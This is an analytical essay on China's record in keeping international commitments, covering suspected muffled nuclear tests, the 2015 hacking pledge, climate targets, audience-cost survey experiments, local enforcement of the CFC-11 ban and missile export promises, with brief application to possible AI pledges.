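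The gain from a hidden test depends on its explosive yield. According to the National Academies, tests below 100 tons are useful for checking safety and developing simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. Rodgers and Bermudez write that a safety experiment might have produced a nuclear yield by accident, as some American ones did in the 1950s.

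So it is still unclear whether China broke its commitment. On-site inspections might have settled the question, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. That requires nine more countries to ratify it, including China and the United States. By not ratifying, both have kept the chance of detecting a breach low.

If the accusation is true, Johnston's argument needs adjusting. A government that muffled its explosions clearly cared what others thought, but that concern led it to hide its tests rather than stop them. Social pressure would then work best on conduct that everyone can see, such as signing a treaty or voting at the UN.

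The accusation has had few visible consequences for China so far. The United States could reciprocate by resuming its own tests, but Rodgers and Bermudez argue that this would mostly help its rivals, who have more to learn from testing because America already has data from 1,054 tests. Washington has kept talking to Beijing instead. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), reported quiet talks about China's growing arsenal. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a CNN source who said China first raised the idea of reciprocal visits. Beijing may want to clear its name, but a tour of its laboratories would not explain what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

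The United States is also trying to get better at detecting muffled nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives for this purpose.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

At the White House on 25 September 2015, Barack Obama said that neither the US nor the Chinese government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, according to the transcript in The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Xi Jinping, appearing with him, made much the same promise. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to review progress twice a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's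 *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

This pledge was a political statement, with no judge and no set penalty. Both sides remained free to spy for military and political purposes. Obama said the United States did not hack companies for commercial gain. If that was true, the pledge required no change from Washington, though it required a large one from Beijing if American accusations were right. It also meant the United States could not respond to a breach by resuming its own commercial hacking. Any pressure on China to comply had to come from other forms of retaliation or from harm to its reputation.

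#### The threat of sanctions

American pressure had been building for more than two years. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by an American security company, gives the sequence:

- February 2013: the security firm Mandiant, later part of FireEye, publicly blamed a Chinese army unit for years of theft from companies.
- May 2014: US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against any foreign government's personnel.
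- April 2015: Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking.
- August and September 2015: newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals.

About a week before Xi's visit, Obama told American business leaders that his government was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on the relationship if China did not resolve the problem. He kept the threat in place after the agreement. At the news conference, he asked whether actions would follow the words and said sanctions remained available.

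#### What FireEye counted

FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it found 262 successful break-ins, of which 182 were in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries, as The Diplomat (2016) reported. The legal blog Lawfare read the monthly numbers off FireEye's chart. Active break-ins fell from between 60 and 70 a month in 2014 to fewer than 10 after the autumn of 2015. (The monthly figures presumably count a long break-in more than once.)

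The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, just before the agreement, according to a news report carried by NDTV. So most of the decline happened before Xi made the pledge.

Hacking of companies continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan, including those of chip makers. These cases do not prove that China broke its commitment. FireEye's head of threat intelligence told Fortune (2016) that it was hard to know whether a state had sponsored the intruders, or whether their motive was economic rather than political or military.

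FireEye could see only the networks it had access to, mainly through its customers, but it had no commercial reason to invent a decline in Chinese hacking. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that the company cut its annual revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because attacks had become smaller and quicker to clean up.

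#### The later charges

American officials later said that China had gone back to commercial hacking. In March 2018, the US Trade Representative cited Chinese hacking of American companies as one of its grounds for new tariffs. That November, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December, US prosecutors charged two men with hacking technology companies over about 12 years, and linked them to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The deputy attorney general said the hacking violated China's commitment, and Britain made a similar accusation. Beijing denied the accusations.

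No court has tried the two men. Even strong evidence of theft might not prove a breach, because the pledge covers only theft for commercial advantage. A jet engine design, for example, could serve an airliner manufacturer or an air force. But if the charges are accurate, some of the hacking never stopped.

#### Why it fell, and why it may have come back

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
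|---|---|---|
| Fear of sanctions and exposure | The fall began soon after the 2014 charges and was steepest while Washington was threatening sanctions | News of imminent sanctions came only at the end of that summer |
| Military reorganization | Xi was bringing hacking units under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain | The main cyber reorganization came on 31 December 2015, after the steepest drop |
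| Better concealment | Outsiders count only the break-ins they find | FireEye saw no coordinated change in the groups' methods |
| Worsening relations | The main public charges of breach came in 2018, as the trade war began | It cannot explain the fall, and some hacking may have continued throughout |

Concealment alone is unlikely to explain the decline. If the groups had kept hacking at the same rate, the share of break-ins that FireEye could see would have had to fall by about 85 per cent in little more than a year. But concealment may explain part of the decline, since the remaining attacks had become "more focused and calculated", according to SecurityWeek.

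Fear of punishment fits the dates best. Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's new chief executive, cited several causes, including the embarrassment of the 2013 exposure and the charges against the officers. Reorganization probably helped too. If Xi wanted army units to concentrate on military targets, some of the commercial work could have moved to the Ministry of State Security, the agency in the 2018 charges. In that case, part of the apparent compliance was a pause while the ministry took over from the army.

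The trade war would have weakened any remaining deterrent, as American tariffs did before China imposed rare earth controls in 2025. But the order of events is uncertain, because hacking may have increased before relations worsened, and American officials had more reason to publicize it afterwards.

The pledge is weak evidence that a leader's promise alone changes Chinese conduct. It is better evidence that Beijing responds to a specific threat from a government that can trace what China's hackers do. The tracing mattered because Washington could hardly have threatened particular people and firms without the evidence that private companies and prosecutors had gathered.

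It is hard to tell how much the alleged breach hurt China. Hacking was only one of several grounds for the 2018 tariffs, which Trump would probably have imposed anyway. His administration had accused China of stealing trade secrets, but it still signed the Phase One trade deal with Beijing in January 2020. Distrust may have affected the deal's terms, since they let Washington judge China's compliance for itself.

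## Does keeping it help or hurt the leadership at home?

Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, but they still need a quiet public and a united party. They have reason to keep a pledge that helps with either, even if no foreign government is checking. They may drop one that causes them trouble at home, however much that harms them abroad.

### Centrality and the three pillars

In *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, Weiss and Wallace (2021) ask how authoritarian states like China pick and choose among international rules. Much of their answer depends on centrality, meaning how closely an issue bears on the Communist Party's hold on power. (They also consider heterogeneity, or how divided firms, ministries, localities and the public are over an issue.) They say that party rule rests on three pillars:

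- **Nationalism:** the party presents itself as the defender of a country that foreigners once humiliated.
- **Economic growth:** people put up with one-party rule partly because it has made them richer.
- **Public safety:** people expect the government to protect them from dangers such as epidemics, bad food and poisonous air.

An issue is central if it could seriously weaken one of these pillars, even if it isn't an official core interest. Beijing's air has never been on the lists of core interests, yet smog became a serious political problem for the party within a few years.

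When centrality is high, the party's needs at home should count for more than foreign pressure or praise. Those needs may favor keeping a commitment, so high centrality does not mean that China will break it.

### How smog changed China's climate policy

China put economic growth first at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009. It had responded to the global financial crisis with a huge building program that needed steel, cement and coal. It offered to cut its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide (CO2) emitted per unit of economic output, by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. But it refused a binding limit on total emissions and resisted international checks on cuts it funded itself.

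Public anger over smog then made coal a safety issue. The US embassy in Beijing was publishing hourly air quality readings, and in January 2013 one reached 755 on a scale that officially stops at 500. In March 2014, Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war on pollution". Coal-burning power stations and steel mills emit both smoke and CO2, so burning less coal would clean the air and give China something to offer in climate talks.

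In November 2014, Xi Jinping said in Beijing, alongside Barack Obama, that China intended its CO2 emissions to peak around 2030. In June 2015, before the Paris climate conference, China also promised to cut carbon intensity by 60 to 65 per cent from its 2005 level by 2030. The party still wanted to control discussion of the subject at home. *Under the Dome*, a Chinese documentary about smog, drew more than 100 million views within days of its release in early 2015, and censors then removed it.

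Beijing eased its curbs on pollution and coal when growth slowed. In 2018, during a trade war, the environment ministry proposed that northern cities cut winter smog by 5 per cent, then settled for 3 per cent. In the first three weeks of March 2020, during the pandemic, officials approved more new coal power than in all of 2019. After power cuts in the autumn of 2021, the government told mines to dig more coal.

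The order of events fits Weiss and Wallace's account well, but smog was not the only reason for the pledges. Chinese solar companies stood to gain from them, Obama had pressed for a joint announcement, and China may have wanted to avoid a repeat of the criticism it received after Copenhagen. Cleaning the air also doesn't necessarily cut carbon, because chimney filters remove soot but not CO2. Beijing's average level of fine particles fell by about two-thirds between 2013 and 2024, while the country's CO2 emissions rose. As the air improved, the party lost one of its domestic reasons to cut carbon.

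The retreat broke no climate pledge. By official figures, China's carbon intensity in 2020 was 48.4 per cent below its 2005 level, more than the cut it had promised at Copenhagen, and its 2030 pledges were not yet due.

### The targets of 2020 and 2025

Xi has since made larger promises.

| Announced | Pledge | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CO2 emissions to peak before 2030 | Probably on course |
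| 2020 | Carbon intensity more than 65 per cent below 2005 by 2030 | In doubt |
| 2020 | Carbon neutrality before 2060 | Too early to judge |
| 2025 | Net greenhouse gas emissions 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035 | Too early to judge |

The pledge to peak emissions looks fairly safe. Emissions were flat or falling for 21 months from March 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months*. Myllyvirta (2026) estimated in *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* that they fell by 1 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. They fell by 3.1 per cent in the third quarter, the largest drop since the pandemic, according to Myllyvirta's *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (2026). The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz contributed heavily to both falls by cutting oil use. The falls count towards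 compliance, but they are weak evidence that Beijing is willing to make sacrifices for the climate, and emissions could rise again when oil becomes cheaper.

The intensity pledge is harder to judge, because China has changed how it measures progress. The five-year plan for 2021–25 set a target of an 18 per cent cut. The cuts China reported each year added up to only 12.4 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*. In September 2025 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said the pandemic and trade tensions had made the intensity targets "more challenging". But the next plan, published in March 2026, reported a cut of 17.7 per cent over the same five years, using a measure with a different scope.

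The choice of measure could decide whether China appears to keep its word. If carbon intensity in 2005 is set at 100, it was 51.6 in 2020, and Xi's pledge requires it to fall below 35 by 2030. The new plan aims for a further cut of 17 per cent by then.

| Cut in 2020–25 | Level in 2025 | Level in 2030 if China meets its new target | Cut since 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4% (old measure) | 45.2 | 37.5 | 62.5% |
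| 17.7% (new measure) | 42.5 | 35.2 | 64.8% |

The second row is only a rough guide because it applies the new measure to a starting point from the old one. On the old measure, China would miss its 2020 pledge but meet the weaker 2015 pledge. On the new measure, it would fall just short of 65 per cent, and a small revision could close the gap.

The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air points out in *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that Xi made the 65 per cent pledge personally. That should have made it embarrassing to miss, yet the new plan's target is lower than the 18 per cent China had just failed to reach on the old measure. IDDRI, a French policy institute, blames the shortfall on continued reliance on heavy industry and on much slower growth than expected during the pandemic.

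Beijing also avoided a firm limit on emissions. The plan dropped a binding target for energy use per unit of output and set no absolute cap on CO2, according to Carbon Brief's *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' mean for climate change?*. A target for carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of output, allows total emissions to rise as the economy grows. If the economy grew by 5 per cent a year, China could cut intensity by 17 per cent in five years while its emissions rose by about 6 per cent.

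#### One pledge, several pillars

Keeping a climate pledge can both strengthen and weaken the party's rule. Burning less coal makes the air safer, but it threatens mining jobs and can leave factories short of power. Clean energy has eased this conflict. Electric cars spread faster in China than almost anyone expected, according to Eco-Business' *China's new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action*, so cutting oil use now supports a large Chinese industry. In other industries, growth still conflicts with cutting emissions. Climate Action Tracker, which rates countries' climate policies, reports that the chemical industry used 15 per cent more coal in 2025 and its emissions rose 12 per cent.

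China's climate record suggests that a forecaster should ask how a pledge affects each pillar now, and what could change that. A recession makes growth more urgent, a disaster makes safety more urgent, and a quarrel with Washington can turn a routine obligation into a test of national pride. A promise to test AI models before release might be popular with Chinese leaders after a serious accident but unwelcome a year later if they thought it was slowing Chinese companies.

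As with core interests, forecasters should decide before Beijing acts which pillar matters most, because with three to choose from they can nearly always find one that fits afterwards. The smog case is fairly convincing because people could measure the pollution and see the anger about it before China made its pledges.

### Do Chinese citizens dislike broken promises?

Going back on a public promise may also anger people at home, whatever they thought of the promise itself. Scholars call this an audience cost, and they used to think it mattered mainly in democracies, where voters can remove a leader. In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks (2008) argued that it can also arise in autocracies, but only if people at home dislike the leader's backing down, some of them can act together to punish the leader, and foreigners can see that this could happen.

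*Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (Li and Chen, 2021) tested the first of these conditions through online surveys of 5,375 Chinese adults in February 2014, October 2014 and May 2015. Li and Chen's 2018 preprint gives the detailed results.

#### Backing down from a threat

The first two waves reused a script that the political scientist Michael Tomz wrote for a survey of Americans. Respondents read that one country had invaded another. In one version, their own government stayed out. In the others, it made a threat or took military action, then backed down. Respondents then said whether they approved of how their government handled it.

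The table shows how many percentage points higher disapproval was when the government backed down than when it stayed out from the start.

| What the government did before backing down | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force, without casualties of its own | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force, with casualties of its own | 13 | 32 |

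In the United States, public disapproval of backing down rose as the government became more deeply involved. In China it didn't rise steadily, and it was lower after a display of force than after words alone. Li and Chen suggest that the Chinese public gave the government some credit for using its military.

The 12-point figure combines two waves with different results. Disapproval rose by 14 points in the second wave but by only 5.6 in the smaller first wave, where the difference could have been chance. Most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have been neutral. Approval fell by 4.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

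#### Breaking a promise to the United Nations

The third wave, with 2,114 respondents, used a scenario closer to an international pledge, a UN peacekeeping mission to a war zone. The comparison group read that China did not take part. The other respondents read that China had promised to send peacekeepers and then either sent them, sent none, or withdrew them midway. The mission failed in every version, so a good outcome could not make any of these choices look wise.

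| What China did | Change in disapproval | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|
| Promised peacekeepers and sent them | −0.1 points | +0.7 points |
| Promised peacekeepers and sent none | +7.3 points | −9.2 points |
| Sent them, then withdrew midway | +10 points | −11 points |

For the two broken promises combined, disapproval was 8.7 points higher than if China had never promised anything. Approval fell by about 10 points, so this time the government did lose supporters.

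Li and Chen compare each outcome with staying out, but a government that has already made a promise has to choose between keeping it and breaking it. In their data, disapproval was 7.4 points higher when China promised and then sent nobody than when it kept its word, and about 10 points higher when it withdrew midway. The experiments on threats don't allow this comparison, because nobody in them read about a government that carried out its threat successfully.

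Respondents who disapproved of the broken promise had to explain why. Of the 256 who gave a usable answer, 62 per cent mentioned damage to China's international reputation or credibility. Another 19 per cent said the mission's failure would hurt China's own interests, and 13 per cent thought China had a duty to help. So a breach that hurts China's reputation abroad may also reduce support for its leaders at home, if people there hear about it.

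A promise to send peacekeepers is easy for the public to like because it shows China acting as a great power. Most AI pledges would instead require restraint or disclosure. The closest research on promises of restraint is political scientist Kai Quek's *Type II Audience Costs* (2017), which studies leaders who promise not to fight and then do. The public punishes these leaders for being inconsistent, and they also lose the approval they would have received for staying out of the conflict.

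### How leaders can make backing down acceptable

Leaders can reduce these costs by choosing their words carefully. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments on China's territorial disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded people of real recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. They also approved more when the government justified restraint by promising future success, or when it recalled China's past mistreatment by foreign powers.

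If the same is true of promises, leaders can win praise for making a vague pledge, and few people at home will be able to say exactly when they have broken it. A pledge with dates and numbers should create a higher audience cost, although officials can sometimes adjust the numbers, as Beijing's change of carbon measure shows.

Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested ways to sell a concession to the Chinese public in a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Four of them raised approval above the level for a concession alone:

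- using economic sanctions instead of force
- describing China as a peaceful nation
- pointing to the cost of a war for China's development
- accepting mediation by the United Nations

In a fifth version, China backed down after an American military threat. Approval was lower than for a concession alone, especially among nationalists and people with hawkish views. Quek and Johnston conclude that American threats could make it harder for Chinese leaders to compromise, if public opinion constrains them at all.

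That result may not apply to every kind of pressure. Washington threatened economic sanctions, not force, before the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking, and Xi still made it. Announcing the pledge alongside Obama, as an equal, may have helped.

In later experiments during the US–China trade war, Quek and John Koo found that Beijing could reduce public disapproval of backing down by describing the outcome as a win, according to the University of Hong Kong page. The effect could weaken if Washington claimed a win in the same terms, even when the American side had backed down. An American president who boasts of having forced China to accept an AI pledge could therefore make the pledge harder for Beijing to keep.

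In an experiment in Japan about a real dispute with China, Quek, Kohama and Tago found that explanations that calmed a leader's own public generally did not repair the country's reputation abroad. A Chinese leader who drops a pledge might likewise persuade people at home but not foreign governments.

### From survey answers to government policy

These results fall well short of showing that public opinion would make Beijing keep a pledge, partly because the samples were unrepresentative. About 90 per cent of the respondents in Li and Chen's first two waves had a college degree, compared with roughly 15 per cent of China's population. When the government backed down, disapproval rose by 10 points among graduates but only 3.8 points among the small number of respondents without degrees, which suggests that the increase could be smaller across the whole country. But the sample was also young,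 and people under 30 reacted less than older people did, so a more representative sample could show either a larger or a smaller increase.

Respondents may also hide what they think. In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, Truex (2025) says surveys probably exaggerate support for the government because the subject is sensitive. This is less damaging to an experiment than to an ordinary poll, because if everyone overstates their approval a little, the difference between two groups stays about the same. But if people are more nervous about criticizing a broken promise than a decision to stay out, the true audience cost is higher than the experiment measures.

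Censorship is a more serious problem, because the experimenters told respondents plainly that the government had broken its word. In practice, most Chinese people would rely on state media to learn of a breach, and state media might not report it or might blame foreigners. An AI company's failure to send test results abroad would be especially easy to keep out of the news. Beijing's control of information is not total, as the smog showed, but people could see the smog for themselves.

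Even people who know about a breach and dislike it may do nothing. In the first wave, Li and Chen gave people who disapproved a short list of possible responses. More than half said they would forward posts online, and only 24 per cent chose to do nothing. In the third wave, respondents answered in their own words. Of those who disapproved, 36 per cent said they would or could do nothing, and another 7 per cent said the government was doing fine. Only 4 per cent mentioned protest. The short list probably made people in the first wave sound more active than they were.

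Senior party members have the most power over China's leaders, but nobody has surveyed them. In the first two waves, backing down raised disapproval by 6.3 points among ordinary party members and by 11 points among everyone else. Li and Chen thought this gap cast some doubt on the idea that party insiders hold leaders to their word. However, party members with degrees were the most willing to complain through official channels. Neither finding shows how a Central Committee member would behave.

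There is little evidence from real events. Li and Chen acknowledge critics who say that nobody has directly shown audience costs at work in practice in any country. Leaders who fear such costs avoid promises they might have to break, so the clearest cases may never occur. If so, the promises China does make would be somewhat more believable than its lack of elections suggests.

#### When keeping the promise is unpopular

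The public may also punish leaders for *keeping* a promise, if doing so looks like a concession to foreigners. The peacekeeping experiment provides little evidence about this, because disapproval was about the same when China sent the troops as when it stayed out. Suppose breaking an AI pledge would raise disapproval by 10 points, but keeping it would raise disapproval by 15 because China would have to admit American inspectors to its laboratories. Breaking the pledge would then carry an audience cost but still be more popular than keeping it.

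The South China Sea award is probably a case of this kind, since there was no visible public anger at the government for rejecting it. Nationalists instead picketed KFC restaurants in several Chinese cities, and state media told them to stop. Obeying the award would have been far riskier for Beijing at home than defying it.

Not everyone in China opposes compromise. CSIS's *Public Opinion in China*, which presents survey work by Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu, finds that people hold diverse views on many policies and do not always support the government's choices. A pledge that the public sees as protecting Chinese people, or as China's own idea, should be easier to keep than the same pledge presented as an American demand.

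Beijing also has reason to exaggerate how much public opinion constrains it. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* observes that Chinese officials often say popular nationalism limits their room for compromise, although the party has extensive means of controlling opinion. Chubb (2026) argues in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* that visible public anger can make a government's threats more effective by drawing foreign attention to them. If Chinese officials said their public would not let them carry out an AI pledge, other governments could check whether censors were removing angry posts about the pledge.

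## Can Beijing make firms and local governments comply?

Even when China's leaders want to keep a promise, much of the work falls to companies and local officials who had no part in making it. Beijing can cut a tariff with one order to its customs service, but to stop factories using a banned gas, it needs thousands of companies to change what they buy and local officials willing to check that they have.

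### How orders from Beijing weaken

Beijing's orders are harder to enforce when firms, ministries, localities and the public are divided over an issue. Weiss and Wallace call such divisions heterogeneity. An issue can be central to party rule without being divisive. Few people in China gain by ignoring the official line on Taiwan, for example. Carbon emissions are more divisive, because a coal-mining province and a maker of solar panels have opposing interests. Groups that stand to lose from a treaty can fail to carry it out, even though they can't vote it down.

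Local officials often side with firms that lose from a treaty. Their superiors promote them largely for meeting targets, and a mayor may move to another post after three or four years. Closing a factory eliminates jobs and reduces tax revenue during that time, while the benefit to the ozone layer is spread over the whole world and several decades. Beijing can add a treaty obligation to the targets, but officials tend to neglect whatever their superiors can't easily measure.

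Beijing also learns about local conditions largely from the officials it evaluates. City and county environment bureaus long depended on local governments for money and staff, and Beijing began moving control of them to the provinces only in 2016.

Suppose a factory saves 300,000 yuan a year by using a banned chemical, and the fine is 1 million yuan. An owner who cares only about money will obey if the yearly chance of being caught is above 30 per cent. Beijing can double the fine by decree, which halves that threshold. But if a local officer warns the factory before each inspection, the chance of being caught is close to zero and doubling the fine has little effect.

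Large companies make this worse, because a city that depends on one employer is reluctant to expose it. Lorentzen, Landry and Yasuda's *Undermining Authoritarian Innovation* (2014) found that cities dominated by big industrial firms were slower to carry out national rules on publishing pollution data. The delay was greatest where the largest firm was in a heavily polluting industry.

Compliance is usually partial, with a rule enforced in some places and ignored in others. This fits Chayes and Chayes's view that many breaches come from a lack of capacity. But Beijing partly controls that capacity, since it decides how many inspectors to fund and which missed targets can end an official's career.

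### Deals that both sides expect to leak

Foreign negotiators know about these problems. *Patently Misleading* (Mertha and Pahre 2005) models negotiations in which governments expect the other side to carry out only part of what it signs, and applies the model to US–China deals on intellectual property. Its results differ from those of older theories about ratification, in which a legislature can reject a treaty outright, so a negotiator with a hostile legislature at home can often win better terms. Partial implementation involves no such veto, because the agreement takes effect and is carried out in part.

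In an invented example, Washington wants China to close 50 of its 100 factories that copy films illegally. Both governments expect local officials to protect half the factories on any list. If the agreement named 50 factories, only 25 would close, so Washington asks for all 100. Beijing can sign because it also expects only 50 to close. Each side gets roughly what it expected, although China has closed only half the factories it agreed to close.

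A shortfall of that kind is weak evidence that China deceived anyone, as is the signature that China accepted a deep commitment, since the text required twice as much as either side expected. But the arrangement is fragile. If Washington expected 80 closures and got 50, it would feel cheated, and Beijing could blame local officials even if it had told them to go slowly.

China's enforcement of its intellectual property agreements with the United States depended heavily on renewed pressure. The two countries signed an agreement on enforcing these rights in February 1995, but a year later Washington was threatening sanctions because factories in southern China were still making pirated discs. The two governments settled in June 1996, after China had closed 15 of the factories.

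The same complaint has followed the Phase One deal. Denson, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says that China has revised its basic laws on patents, copyrights and trade secrets to match its commitments, but that its practice falls short. Some of Denson's examples are failures to police online piracy, which could reflect a lack of capacity. Others are decisions by China's patent office and courts to invalidate American patents. Local evasion does not explain these decisions, because the patent office and courts are part of the state.

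### CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 in refrigerators and to make the bubbles in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required developing countries to phase out this family of gases by 2010. China joined the treaty in 1991, received money from a fund financed by industrialized countries, and reported that it had met the deadline.

In May 2018, scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and European universities reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 levels in the air were falling only about half as fast as they had from 2002 to 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 (±5,000) tonnes a year since 2013 (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, but the scientists thought someone was making the gas again, probably in East Asia.

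#### The factories

UN Environment (2018) acknowledged that by late June the *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had pointed to eight factories in China. The next month, EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11 in foam. Executives called this common practice in their industry.

EIA estimated that the industry emitted about 10,300 to 12,200 tonnes a year from 2012 to 2017, within the scientists' range. The estimate relied on what company executives said about use of the gas, and they may have exaggerated, which makes the match weaker evidence. However, later laboratory tests found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies that EIA had investigated.

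Foam makers used CFC-11 to save money. China had begun phasing out HCFC-141b, the gas that had replaced it in foam, because the Montreal Protocol also restricts HCFC-141b. The price of HCFC-141b rose while stricter fire and energy standards for buildings were changing what the foam industry had to supply. Carrying out one ozone commitment therefore made it more profitable to break another, in an industry of small and medium-sized firms that were hard to monitor.

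Local enforcement seems to have failed in different ways in different places. *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*, an article in the refrigeration trade publication Cooling Post, reports a factory representative's claim that local officers warned of inspections in advance. It also reports that a refrigerator manufacturer told the *New York Times* that nobody had come to check what the factory was using.

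#### Beijing's response

China first reacted publicly at a treaty meeting in July 2018, where its delegation condemned EIA's "baseless accusations" and said its own investigation so far did not support them. Yet the government was already following up EIA's leads, which it had been receiving since 19 June. At a news conference that month, the environment ministry promised to punish offenders, as China Daily's *Ministry reiterates zero-tolerance toward use of banned ozone-depleting substance* reported.

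Later that summer, the Chinese embassy in London reported inspection results for 19 foam companies, which EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* summarizes. Inspectors had found no CFCs at 12 of them and CFC-11 at one, and were still investigating six. They had also found two businesses making CFCs. A national campaign from August to October covered 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in materials at ten. By November, China was telling other treaty members that its monitoring system was "extremely weak".

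*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park et al., May 2019) used air measurements from two stations, in South Korea and Japan, to trace part of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. It estimated that eastern China emitted 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. This increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The stations are poorly placed to detect emissions from the rest of China, so nobody could say where the remainder came from.

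A center under the environment ministry replied that large-scale use of CFC-11 was "impossible" (Hou 2019, *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*). It argued that sales of legal foaming agents from 2011 to 2017 matched the industry's foam output, leaving little room for CFC-11. But those figures came from the industry's own association, and a company hiding an illegal ingredient has reason to report a legal one. The low number of positive inspections is also weak evidence, because the inspection campaign began weeks after the story had appeared around the world.

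The authorities missed far more CFC-11 than they seized. They destroyed 84 tonnes from cases between 2010 and mid-2018, and seized another 29.9 tonnes in the second half of 2018. Together that is less than 2 per cent of the extra gas that Rigby and colleagues traced to eastern China for a single year.

#### The fall, and what Beijing knew

CFC-11 emissions then dropped quickly. Eastern China emitted 5,000 tonnes in 2019, give or take 1,000, according to measurements published in 2021. That was about 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–17, and also less than in 2008–12. But up to an additional 112,000 tonnes had built up in eastern China, mostly in foam, and will leak for years.

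The enforcement campaigns, which Yang credits with the fall, probably helped but can't be the whole explanation. Emissions of two related gases, one of them an ingredient of CFC-11, fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017–18. Some factories may have stopped before anyone exposed them, perhaps because of a wider crackdown on pollution at the time.

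| Evidence | What it established | What it left open about the state's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Global air measurements, 2018 | Someone was probably making CFC-11 again, most likely in East Asia | Which government was responsible, and so what it knew |
| EIA's investigation, 2018 | Many Chinese foam companies used the gas | Whether anyone above local level knew |
| Korean and Japanese measurements, 2019 | Eastern China's emissions had risen sharply | Whether Chinese officials had seen any sign of the rise |
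| Measurements published in 2021 | Emissions had fallen back by 2019 | Whether Beijing had just learned of the problem or had just decided to act |

The best evidence of what officials knew is Beijing's own figures, since air samples can't show this. The figures include 14 CFC-11 cases between 2010 and mid-2018, so the ministry knew that some companies were breaking the ban. It probably didn't know the scale of the violations, because it had no network of its own for measuring these gases in the air. But it also had reason not to find out, since that would have meant paying for monitoring that might embarrass China.

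The CFC-11 case is best described as evasion by firms, with help or neglect from local officials. The leadership had little to gain from letting small foam makers save money by using a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty China liked to be praised for following.

### Missile technology exports

China's record on missile technology is harder to interpret, because some of the suppliers belong to the state. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of governments founded in 1987, restricts exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of the parts and materials for making them. China is not a member, but it has made a series of promises linked to the group's rules:

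- In 1992 it undertook to observe the guidelines, and Washington lifted sanctions it had imposed over missile sales to Pakistan.
- In 1994, after further sanctions over Pakistan, it promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles above the limit.
- In November 2000 it promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons.
- In August 2002 it published export rules and a list of controlled goods.

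These were political statements, and no outside body had authority to rule on whether China complied, although the 2002 rules bind companies under Chinese law. China applied to join the group in 2004, but the members did not admit it.

American sanctions continued under every later president. The United States sanctioned China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation, a state-owned arms company, in 1991, 2006 and 2013, among other years. In 2006 it also sanctioned the company of Li Fangwei, a private trader known as Karl Lee. American prosecutors charged Li in 2009 and 2014, alleging that he had used front companies to keep supplying Iran's missile program. In 2024 the United States sanctioned Xi'an Longde Technology twice within five months over supplies for Pakistan's missiles.

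#### Unable or unwilling?

The argument that Beijing is unable to control exporters is strongest for private traders. Many missile materials have civilian uses, and a trader can change a company's name faster than a licensing office can investigate it. In April 2025, for example, the US Treasury sanctioned Chinese suppliers of sodium perchlorate, an industrial chemical from which Iran can make rocket fuel. The pattern of exports also changed after the 1990s, as American complaints shifted from complete missiles to parts, materials and know-how. One would expect this if Beijing had stopped the sales it controlled directly but struggled to stop the others.

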